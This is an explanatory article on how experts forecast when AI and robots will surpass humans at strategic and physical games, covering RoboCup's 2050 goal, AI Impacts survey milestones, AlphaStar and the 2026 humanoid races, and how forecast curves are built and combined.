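# When AI will surpass humans at physical and strategic games: what experts forecast and why they disagree

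## The games, the forecasters and how a forecast is expressed

RoboCup is an international robotics competition best known for its football tournaments between teams of robots. Since the first official tournament in 1997, its organisers have aimed for humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at football by 2050. But when Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023) polled 39 members of the RoboCup community in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, 27 thought that the humans would win a match in 2050.

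Forecasts about other games vary just as widely. Surveys and forecasting sites have asked when machines will beat the best humans at games from Go and StarCraft to running and table tennis, and answers to a single question can be decades apart. Some of that variation is real disagreement about technology, and the rest comes from how the question defines a win, who answers it, and how people express uncertainty about a date in numbers.

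### The 2050 goal

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia raised the idea of robots playing football in a 1992 paper. According to RoboCup's own history, the competition originated with a separate group of Japanese researchers, who met in Tokyo in October 1992 to look for grand challenges in artificial intelligence. In June 1993 Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Hiroaki Kitano decided to launch a robot contest, which they first named after Japan's new professional football league. Within a month researchers abroad were asking to join, and the founders renamed it the Robot World Cup Initiative. Over 40 teams came to the first official games in 1997, the year IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

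In Sony AI's *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI* (2021), Peter Stone, who competed in RoboCup as a doctoral student and later became its president, credits Kitano with making the challenge concrete. RoboCup's goal, stated in its *Objective*, is for "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat "the winner of the most recent World Cup" under official FIFA rules by the middle of the 21st century.

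The founders wanted a successor to computer chess, which had given researchers a standard problem on which to compare methods but by 1997 was nearly exhausted as a research problem. They also wanted what they called a landmark project, like the Apollo programme, with a goal that had little direct economic value but would appeal to the public and be hard enough to force a series of technical breakthroughs.

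RoboCup chose the date by analogy. It reasons that fifty years separated the Wright brothers' first aircraft from the Apollo mission, that another fifty separated the first digital computers from Deep Blue, and that a humanoid footballer should need about as long. (The first interval was nearer sixty-six years, from 1903 to 1969.) The argument doesn't take into account how fast robots were improving in the 1990s. The founders were also unsure of the timing. *RoboCup*, an early paper by Kitano, Asada and colleagues, named Brazil's World Cup team as the side to beat and gave the time needed as "decades of efforts, if not centuries". The same sentence on RoboCup's website today omits "if not centuries".

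theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* (2019) described the 2050 goal as an objective and not a prediction. Stone's own comment in that article was drier: AI researchers had learned to date such challenges after their own retirement, because the dates are so uncertain. Manuela Veloso, another early participant, had made a similar point in her introduction to Burkhard, Asada and colleagues (2004), *RoboCup*, where she called the goal "an audacious challenge" and denied that it was an exact scientific one. So a RoboCup member who spends a career on the 2050 goal and bets on the humans is not being inconsistent. The goal says what to work on. A forecast has to say how likely success is, and by when.

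### Strategic and physical games

In a strategic game, such as chess, Go or poker, the outcome depends on the choice of moves and not on physical skill. In a physical game, such as running, table tennis or football, the outcome depends at least partly on moving a body or an object in the real world. This distinction follows Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024), who in *The human in the loop Perspectives and challenges for RoboCup 2050* contrast the "purely cognitive" contests of chess and Go with football's mixture of cognitive and physical demands.

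Some games are hard to classify as physical or strategic. StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, rewards fast hands in human players, but it counts as strategic because a program can send commands directly to the game. Simulated football is not a physical game either, however realistic the simulated players, because nothing in it moves in the real world.

RoboCup's founders listed five differences between chess and robot football: football changes while the player is thinking, runs in real time, hides part of the situation, gives the player raw sensor readings instead of symbols, and spreads control over several players. Later results have made most of these differences less useful for separating what machines can do from what they cannot. Poker and StarCraft both hide information, and StarCraft also runs in real time. In *Robot football*, Feingold quotes Stone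 counting both games, along with chess and draughts, among the pursuits that AI has conquered. Football still differs from these games because a player has to perceive a real pitch and move a real body across it.

Machines now lead in the best-known strategic games. In physical games, their standing depends on the sport. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) notes that humanoid robots have beaten a human half-marathon record, but it calls the gap between robot footballers and a World Cup side enormous. At RoboCup 2025, a human team beat the winning humanoid team. Alessandra Rossi, a trustee of the RoboCup Federation who played for the human team, said in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the robots were "surprisingly fast". A year later, the University of Texas team finished fourth of 22 in its division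 with software that repeatedly tried to pass free kicks to a teammate when none was on the field, according to UT Austin (2026).

### Who makes the forecasts

Four groups supply most of the forecasts: AI researchers, roboticists, practised forecasters and the general public.

The largest surveys are of AI researchers, and the research group AI Impacts has run them since 2016. These researchers know the learning methods behind the victories at Go and poker, and they see early how quickly those methods improve. Most of them have no experience keeping a two-legged robot upright on grass. The surveys also don't score their forecasts, so a researcher can be excellent at building systems and not know how accurate his or her forecasts are.

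The roboticists know about motors, batteries, balance and breakage. They tend to split a distant goal into parts and date each part. Before a RoboCup workshop in 2003, the organisers sent participants a questionnaire. Burkhard and colleagues report that the answers gave 10 to 20 years for perception good enough for an outdoor pitch with changing light, and 15, 20 or even 30 years for robust humanoid hardware that could move on such a pitch and handle a ball as people do. Each estimate can be checked separately, which is an advantage over a single date for the whole goal.

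Experts who know today's machines well can still make poor forecasts. Jacky Baltes, a roboticist who heads an international robot-sport federation, told theScore in 2019 that a humanoid might be 40 years away from outrunning a child over any distance. Seven years later, humanoids had beaten a human half-marathon record. Baltes also predicted that going from beating a five-year-old to beating the world champion would take only another five or ten years, and that part of his forecast was more accurate.

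Practised forecasters regularly estimate probabilities and are scored on them. Some use public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability and the site later compares it with what happened. Superforecasters are the small fraction of participants who did best in forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who gave them that name. Both groups have practice in starting from how often similar things have happened, and in calibration, which means that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Few of them know much about actuators, and their scores come mostly from questions that closed within months or a few years. Skill at those questions may not carry over to one about 2050.

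Members of the public lack both technical knowledge and a record of scored forecasts. But many know the sports well, sometimes better than the researchers, and may have a better sense of what a world-class player does under pressure. Polls of the public are better evidence of what people expect and how they understand a question than of when a robot will win.

### A forecast as a curve

In 2021 Stone called a robot victory by 2050 "certainly plausible" in the BBC's *Can football-playing robots beat the World Cup winners by 2050?*, but added that he would not bet much on it or against it. This loose forecast suggests a probability somewhere in the middle for 2050, but doesn't indicate what probability he would give for 2040 or 2070.

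A complete forecast gives, for every year t, the probability that the event will have happened by then. If T is the unknown year of the event, the forecast is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). F never falls as t increases, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

Take an invented case. A forecaster considers when a robot will first beat the world's best badminton player in a singles match, and writes down five points on the curve:

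| By the end of | Probability that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2042 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The median date is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2042. The quartiles are the years by which it reaches 25% and 75%, here 2035 and 2060. This forecaster sees a 50% chance that the win comes between 2035 and 2060, a 25% chance that it comes earlier, and a 25% chance that it comes later or never. The lower quartile is seven years before the median, and the upper quartile is eighteen years after it. Technology forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because an event can't come sooner than the present but can be delayed indefinitely. The last 10% covers every year after 2100 and the possibility that the win never happens.

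A median date of 2042 means that the forecaster thinks the win is as likely to come before 2042 as after it, not that they expect it in that year. If the curve rises evenly between the points in the table, the same forecaster gives the robot about a 43% chance of winning by 2040 and about a 61% chance by 2050. They would therefore answer "probably not" if asked whether the robot will win by 2040, and "probably" if asked about 2050.

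The median date also moves later as time passes without a robot victory. Suppose that 2042 ends without one and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 50% probability assigned to dates up to then is ruled out, and the remaining 50% must be rescaled to total 100%. The chance of a win by 2060 is now (75 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 50%, so the median has moved eighteen years, to 2060, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. Someone who gives a 60% chance to "never" has no median date, because that curve levels off at 40%.

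Many published forecasts give much less information than a curve. The 27 RoboCup members who expected humans to win in 2050 said only which result they expected, so a member who gave the humans a 55% chance would have answered the same way as one who gave them 99%. When a survey does collect curves, researchers usually merge them into one, and the method they choose affects the resulting date.

### Resolution

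Resolution is the ruling on whether a forecast event has happened under the wording of the question. Forecasting sites write their criteria in advance and later announce a ruling. A survey usually describes the event in a sentence or two, and readers have to judge for themselves years later whether it has happened.

It is easy to judge whether a computer has surpassed humans at chess. As Rossi and colleagues point out, the computer could choose its moves by any means, and if it won, it was the better player. Football is harder to judge because FIFA's rules do not limit a player's size or shape. A robot as large as the goal could block every shot, and another could fire the ball into the net from a cannon. A team of such robots might comply with the rules and win, but few people would agree that robots had become better than humans at football. The 2050 goal is also ambiguous in smaller ways.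 It does not specify the men's or the women's World Cup, and people could argue over whether a victory in 2051 came "by the middle of the 21st century".

A robot soccer match in July 2026 shows how a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. Two German teams, B-Human and HTWK Robots, played in Incheon, South Korea, and B-Human won 4–0. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) announced it as the first full eleven-a-side match between full-sized humanoid robots. But DFKI (2026), the German research centre that runs B-Human jointly with the University of Bremen, reported that the match lasted one half, and The Next Web called the players small. A forecasting site might have asked in 2025 whether humanoid robots would play a full eleven-a-side match before 2027. The answer would be yes if "full" referred to the number of players and no if it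 referred to the length of the game. Two forecasters who agreed about robotics but read the word differently could have given very different probabilities.

### Elo ratings

Where players meet often and someone records the results, a rating can show how close a machine has come to the best humans before it beats them. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo, is the usual scale. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player leads another by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

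E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A 400-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 91 points. After each game both ratings shift in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. A favourite who wins gains little, and one who loses drops a good deal.

Only differences between ratings matter, so a machine's rating is comparable with a human's only if the two have played each other or share opponents. Chess programs met that condition for decades before 1997, and a forecaster in 1990 could extend a line of their ratings towards the world champion's. RoboCup names the rating as a major reason for the success of chess as a research problem, because it let anyone see how far the programs had come. Robot football has no such record, so forecasters of the 2050 goal have to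 judge by other means how far away it is. The robots play almost entirely against other robots, and the organisers review the rules every year to bring the game closer to real conditions, so even the scores of two successive tournaments may not be comparable.

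## What counts as surpassing humans at a game

Even in chess, where ratings made the machines' progress easy to follow, the date a computer surpassed the best human depends on the definition. Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. A forecast of 1996 was therefore right only if one win is enough.

Forecasters have more to disagree about in other games. The human opponent can be an average player, a professional or the world champion. Beating a runner can mean winning a race against them or recording a faster time on another day and course. People also differ on whether the machine needs a human-like body, whether an operator may steer it, and how much it may see or practise. Some forecasting questions are about when a victory will happen, while others are about when it will become possible.

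### The AI Impacts wordings

The wording of each milestone in the AI Impacts surveys settles some of these points. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which ran in May and June 2016, and later surveys repeated its milestones with only minor edits. The descriptions below come from the 2023 survey, which is printed in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Angry Birds is a video game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult.

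| Game | Human standard | What the machine must do | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The best players | Defeat them | It trains "only on as many games" as they have played |
| StarCraft 2 | The best players | Win at least 50% of the time | It plays from "a video of the screen" |
| Angry Birds | The best players | Play better than they do | The levels are new |
| Atari video games | "Professional game testers" | Outperform them on all Atari games | It has "no game-specific knowledge" |
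| 5 km race | "The fastest human runners" | Beat them through city streets | It uses "a bipedal robot body" |

The conditions in the last column make several of these milestones much harder than their short names suggest. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, two months before the first survey. The Go milestone was still unmet only because it limits how much the program can train. The survey text estimates that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the perhaps 50,000 Lee had played in his life. The milestone therefore mainly tests how fast a program learns from experience, and a respondent could give it a late date while accepting that computers already played Go better than people.

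The running robot must have two legs, which makes the question one about balance and locomotion. Without that condition, a self-driving car could outpace any runner over 5 km, and the result would teach us little. The wording doesn't cover remote control, battery changes or falls, and it doesn't specify how closely the robot's proportions must match a person's.

### How many wins, and against whom

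StarCraft's is the only one of the five milestones that specifies a win rate. This matters because a clearly weaker player can win occasionally. Suppose a machine wins 20% of its games against a champion, with no draws, which puts it about 240 Elo points behind. Over ten games, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of winning at least one. A question that requires only one win would very likely resolve as "yes", even though the champion is still a much better player.

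A run of wins is better evidence than a single win. A machine as strong as its opponent has a (½)⁵ chance, about 3%, of winning five games in a row, so a 5–0 score is a fairly good sign that the machine is stronger than that opponent under those conditions. Poker takes far more games to judge, because luck decides so many of them. Respondents to the surveys estimate when a machine will play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", which is a sensible wording because it depends on the machine's strength and not on one tournament result.

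It can be just as hard to say how good the human opponents are. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the "human baseline" on 57 Atari games. Grace, the surveys' lead author, examined the claim in *Atari early* (2020). For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from professional game testers, as the milestone requires. But the testers had practised each game for only about two hours, and a quick online search turned up higher scores by other people, so the testers were probably not among the best players.

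Atari also released many more than 57 games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable ones, so Agent57 could probably play the rest too. Grace concluded that, more likely than not, the milestone was feasible, but allowed a few weeks for someone to find a problem with the result.

### Feasible or demonstrated

The surveys ask when each task will be feasible, meaning that one of the wealthiest labs "could implement it in less than a year". They tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible for years before anyone cares enough to demonstrate it.

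Angry Birds may be such a task. In a February 2023 post, the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the 2016 milestones against public results, counting a milestone as met only if somebody had openly achieved it. Nobody had met the Angry Birds milestone, or the Atari one that Grace had thought feasible three years before. Readers suggested that no major lab had seriously tried Angry Birds, and one joked that solving it might get a researcher fired for wasting time. The post's author largely agreed. After less than fifteen minutes' thought, he roughly guessed that the top labs would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four unmet tasks if they had attempted them a year earlier. The four tasks were Angry Birds, Go with limited training, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play.

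Feasibility is closer to what a technology forecaster wants to know, since it doesn't depend on which games interest labs. But to rule on it, a judge has to imagine a project that never took place, and two careful judges can imagine it differently.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's StarCraft 2 program, AlphaStar, beat two professionals in private matches in December 2018. It won 5–0 against Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, who was playing a faction he did not normally use. A week later it won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who ranked higher and specialised in that faction. DeepMind (2019) announced the victories the next month and stressed that they had come "without any game restrictions". MaNa beat a new version of the program in a live match on the day of the announcement.

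*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) explains that AlphaStar received a list of units and buildings with their positions and condition, and sent commands directly to the game instead of using a screen and mouse. In the ten games it won, it could also take in the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. A human sees about one screenful and has to spend actions moving the view. The version that lost to MaNa had a similar limit on its view, but it had trained for only half as long as the versions that beat him, so the defeat doesn't show how much the wide view mattered. A StarCraft website headlined its report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), and a reader objected that the record was 10–0 with one interface and 0–1 with the other.

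The argument over speed lasted longer. Players measure speed in actions per minute. In their second game, MaNa averaged 270 to AlphaStar's 180, and his fastest five seconds reached a rate of 615 to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was mostly switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came in battle, where each command was precise and useful. Korzekwa went through 15 other professional games and found that humans in combat usually peaked at 200–350 actions per minute, with no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 in combat for over five seconds on six occasions. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which moments were combat, but the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that speed substantially affected the result.

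AlphaStar had other advantages that attracted less attention. The two professionals faced eleven different versions of the program in eleven games, so neither could learn one version's habits and exploit them in the next game. Some versions had practised for the equivalent of 200 years, or about ten million games. The StarCraft milestone has no limit on practice games like the one in the Go milestone, which would have ruled those versions out.

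DeepMind then tightened the conditions with advice from professional players and from Blizzard, the game's publisher. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a version that had to move a camera around the map, could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and reacted after a delay of about a tenth of a second or more. This limit on actions is hard to compare with a human's rate because one of the program's actions could count as up to three on the game's own counter, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), so 22 actions in five seconds could register as nearly 800 a minute. Vinyals and colleagues report that the program's peak rates stayed well below those of human players.

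This version played anonymously on the public European server in 2019 and earned a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that it had beaten "all but the very best humans", an exception that matters if the milestone is about the best players. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so the remaining 0.2% was about 180 people. Under Blizzard's rating formula, someone rated 500 points above AlphaStar would beat it in about 81% of games. Because the games were anonymous, they also did not test AlphaStar against opponents who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses, as the researchers acknowledge.

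TLO, a co-author of the paper who helped set the limits, said that playing AlphaStar felt "very fair". MaNa thought the new limits made for compelling games but could still spot weaknesses. The researchers write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches.

In 2019, Korzekwa considered the survey's StarCraft milestone still open despite AlphaStar, because the survey specified a program that plays from video of the screen. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, by the same researcher, dates superhuman play to 2018, based on AlphaStar's win over MaNa. The two verdicts are compatible because the 2018 date counts outplaying a leading professional by any means, while the survey's milestone requires a program to do so with roughly what a human sees.

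Rethink Priorities at first counted the milestone as met, but changed its verdict after a reader objected. Part of the difficulty was the phrase "the best human players". If it means professionals, AlphaStar had beaten them more than half the time. The post took it to mean the very best, and noted that AlphaStar had beaten Serral, a top player, only two times in three while Serral was under heavy restrictions. Two in three is above the 50% threshold, so this part of the case against AlphaStar depends on the restrictions.

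Another reader thought that either verdict was reasonable. The milestone sets no limit on speed, so a lab could have removed AlphaStar's, and it could have trained an image-recognition system to turn the screen into the list of units that AlphaStar needed. Training such a system does seem feasible, since people who knew more about machine learning had told Korzekwa much the same in 2019. It is less certain that removing the speed limit would have helped. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit in simplified experiments, the program got worse, possibly because it concentrated on refining small manoeuvres and learned fewer strategies. But the fast version that could see the whole map had won all ten of its games against professionals.

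AlphaStar did not demonstrate the milestone as worded. It may well have made the milestone feasible, but that is a judgement about a program that nobody had publicly shown by early 2023. Which reading to use depends partly on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants to know whether a computer could win a StarCraft tournament has no reason to discount the computer's speed. Korzekwa was more interested in whether AI makes better decisions than people, and a win that comes from faster commands is poor evidence of that.

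### The humanoid runs of 2026

In a running race speed is the whole contest, so arguments about the robots' results concern the course, the body and outside help.

On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese electronics company Honor, won the second Humanoid Robot Half Marathon in Beijing. Global Times (2026) gives its net time as 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Engadget, as quoted in Slashdot's *Humanoid Robots Run 100 Meters Faster Than Usain Bolt's Record Pace* (2026), reports the same time. That is almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before.

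The sprints took place in August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing's indoor speed skating oval. People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reported 2,056 robots from 666 teams. On the opening day, Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 m in 9.39 seconds, and Lightning ran it in 9.47. Both times were faster than Usain Bolt's 2009 world record of 9.58 seconds.

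Those were only heats, and the robots soon ran faster. Global Times lists two more Tiangong times in the preliminaries, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds, then 8.86 for Tiangong Ultra and 8.94 for Lightning on the fourth day. *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds. The first result was clearly not a fluke, since two designs ran under Bolt's time on more than one day. These times all come from the category for large robots. Small robots were slower, with a winning time of 11.98 seconds according to Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026).

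Randolph reported in Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that most of the robots in the opening day's 100 m crashed into the padded wall beyond the finish, and one caught fire. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) described robots collapsing one by one after the final, with some leaving on stretchers. None of this affects the times, because a sprinter who falls after crossing the line has still run the distance, and the rules of athletics don't score how a runner slows down.

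Remote control would matter more. McAllen (2026), in *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games*, writes that the organisers had reclassified track events such as the 400 m, the 1,500 m and the 4 × 100 m relay as fully autonomous, with no human control or intervention. The 100 m is not among those examples, so the 400 m is better evidence that a robot can outrun people without help. Tiangong Ultra won the 400 m in 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03. The other three finalists all finished in under 41 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

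The AI Impacts milestone is a 5 km race through city streets against the fastest human runners. None of these races was that one, but Lightning's half-marathon comes closest. At its average pace, Lightning would cover 5 km in about 11:57, faster than the 12:35 track record that Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda set in 2020, and it averaged that pace over more than four times the distance. Since the survey's definition of "feasible" gives a well-funded lab up to a year to prepare, the milestone was very probably feasible by April 2026.

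The remaining doubt is about the conditions of the half-marathon, which can't be judged from a finishing time. A robot that follows a cleared lane or is steered by an operator might not cope with an ordinary street race among other runners. If helpers lifted it after a fall or changed its battery, some people would also say it had not run the race by itself. Batteries should matter less over 5 km, because a robot that can run for twelve minutes on one charge needs no change. Steering is the more serious issue because the survey presented the milestone as a task for AI. The milestone's wording does not forbid steering, but most respondents would surely have assumed the robot found its own way.

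The absence of a human rival matters less in running than it would in football or tennis, because runners can do little to slow one another down. A strict reading of the milestone could still require a race against the best humans at the stated distance, in which case these events would not qualify.

"Robots beat humans at running" is a looser claim. It is true of times over 100 m, 400 m and the half-marathon, but not if running includes what people do without thinking, such as dodging a pedestrian, crossing rough ground or stopping. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned after the half-marathon that people who see a machine do one thing well tend to credit it with a human's general competence. Randolph, who quotes him, also judges that the robots still fall far short of a human athlete's agility and balance.

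The table compares AlphaStar's results and two of the robot runs with the main criteria. For the runs, the milestone in the last two rows is the 5 km race.

| Question | AlphaStar v. MaNa, December 2018 | AlphaStar online, 2019 | Half-marathon, April 2026 | 100 m final, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than most human competitors? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better than the very best? | Not shown | No | Yes, by time | Yes, by time |
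| Head-to-head with humans? | Yes, 5–0 | Yes | No, against a record | No, against a record |
| Humanoid body? | Not relevant | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Free of remote control? | Yes | Yes | The time alone cannot show | The time alone cannot show |
| Same information as a human? | No | Closer, but no video | Not required | Not required |
| Same amount of practice? | No | No | Not required | Not required |
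| Survey milestone demonstrated as worded? | No | No | No, different race | No, different race |
| Survey milestone feasible? | Arguable | Arguable | Very probably | Too short a race to tell |

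## What AI researchers forecast for games, and how their answers were combined

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered the most recent AI Impacts survey with published results. Their combined forecasts gave every game milestone at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. Grace and colleagues published the final version of these results in October 2025. There has been a later survey. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from 2024 should be out soon, but none seem to have appeared since.

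A forecast date such as 2033 is the result of a fairly long calculation. Each researcher answered questions about only a few of the milestones, none drew a probability curve, and half gave probabilities without naming a date. How the organisers ask the questions and combine the answers can move a date by years, or by decades for the most distant events.

### Who answered

AI Impacts ran the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. A separate group ran the 2019 survey, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. All four surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, chiefly NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML.

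| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

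The forecast for each game comes from far fewer people than these totals. In 2023 each respondent was asked about four of 39 tasks, which left around 250 usable estimates per task. In 2016 only 24 people gave dates for the StarCraft milestone and 28 for the 5 km race. Two or three unusual respondents could have shifted those results noticeably, so a difference of a year or two between games in the 2016 survey means little.

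The low response rates have drawn criticism. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling recipients only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and by offering everyone $50 after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. They also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when AI would outdo people at everything, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

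The reader's objection matters most for questions about the dangers of AI. Willingness to fill in a survey is less obviously related to how soon someone expects AI to beat humans at poker. The shortage of industry respondents could matter more for the game forecasts, since feasibility depends on what wealthy labs could do, and people inside those labs presumably know more about that.

Most respondents' lack of experience with robots is a further problem for the 5 km race forecast. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might not represent the field of AI as a whole. They were somewhat reassured by a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median roboticist expected human-level AI by 2065 and the median AI expert by 2061, close to their own respondents' answer. But they added that the groups could still differ on other topics, and the speed of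 two-legged robots is an obvious one on which they might.

### The dates for each game

The surveys contain eight game milestones. Two of them test quick learning: the 20-minute Atari task, and playing a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes.

Grace and colleagues printed the 2016 medians as numbers of years, which the table below converts into dates. They only plotted the 2022 and 2023 medians on charts, but the 2023 dates can be narrowed down from their text. Every game had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. According to their preprint, the only six of the 39 tasks below that level were two in mathematics, two in machine learning research, wiring a house, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The combined forecast also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, and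 four of the games come before that task on the chart, which is ordered from the earliest median to the latest.

The fourth column compares 2022 with 2023, using only the respondents who were asked how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging.

| Milestone | Answers in 2016 | Median date in 2016 | Change in years ahead, 2022 to 2023 | Median date in 2023 |
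|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, new levels | 39 | 2019 (3.0 years ahead) | 0.2 fewer | By 2028 |
| World Series of Poker | 37 | 2020 (3.6) | 1.0 fewer | By 2028 |
| StarCraft 2 from video | 24 | 2022 (6.0) | 0.5 more | By 2028 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 33 | 2023 (6.6) | 1.6 fewer | By 2028 |
| All Atari games | 38 | 2025 (8.8) | 0.4 more | By 2033 |
| New computer game in ten minutes | 44 | 2028 (12.4) | 2.4 fewer | By 2033 |
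| 5 km race on two legs | 28 | 2028 (11.8) | 3.5 fewer | By 2033 |
| Go with human-level practice | 42 | 2034 (17.6) | 1.6 fewer | By 2033 |

All the median dates come from making a curve for each respondent and then averaging the curves. For each milestone, the charts also show the range from 25% to 75% probability as a bar around the median, again without giving the numbers.

The expected order of the games hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Researchers again expected Angry Birds first, then poker, StarCraft, the 20-minute Atari task and the full set of Atari games, with Go last. Only the new computer game and the 5 km race swapped places, and their 2016 forecasts were half a year apart. The respondents were largely different people, so this suggests that researchers share a fairly stable idea of which games are harder for machines, even when their forecast dates change.

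The race is the only physical game among the eight. In 2016, researchers expected machines to reach that milestone before two of the strategic ones, Go and the new computer game, both of which limit how much the machine may practise.

Most of the changes between 2022 and 2023 are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is the race, for which the forecast fell by 3.5 years (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.8). Respondents gave their forecasts in years from the survey date, and the two surveys were about fourteen months apart. If the comparison uses those numbers as entered, a forecast would fall by a little over one year even if respondents still expected the same date. That would account for all of the change for poker and most of it for Go and the 20-minute Atari task.

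Over the longer period, however, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results. This was bound to happen for Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task, whose 2016 median dates had all passed by October 2023. AI Impacts kept every task in the survey, whether or not the organisers thought machines could already do it. Respondents could only name dates from 2023 onwards, so even those who thought a task was already feasible had to give a date later than the 2016 median. The later dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about games. Go was the only game whose 2023 median was no later than its 2016 median, and the difference may be only a few months.

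Zhang and colleagues found that respondents to their 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, whereas respondents in 2022 and 2023 mostly expected them later. Opinion may have shifted and then reversed. But according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team had reworded or altered many of the questions, and in this field a change of wording can easily produce a difference of that size. One advantage of the 2019 survey is that the team recontacted 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, which makes it possible to distinguish researchers changing their minds from a change in who responds.

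### From three numbers to a curve

For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. One person might put the chance of an AI winning at poker at 10% within three years, 50% within five and 90% within eight. Those are three points on that person's curve F(t), the probability that the milestone will be feasible within t years. To combine hundreds of such answers, the organisers needed the rest of each person's curve.

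They fill it in with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then tails off to the right. The density at t years is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. F(t) is the area under this density up to t. Its shape suits technology forecasts, which are often lopsided in the same way.

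For each person and milestone, a computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. If the answers are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), it minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

The last step is to average the curves. For each year, the organisers take everyone's probability for that year and calculate the mean:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

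This average is the aggregate forecast, from which the published median date comes.

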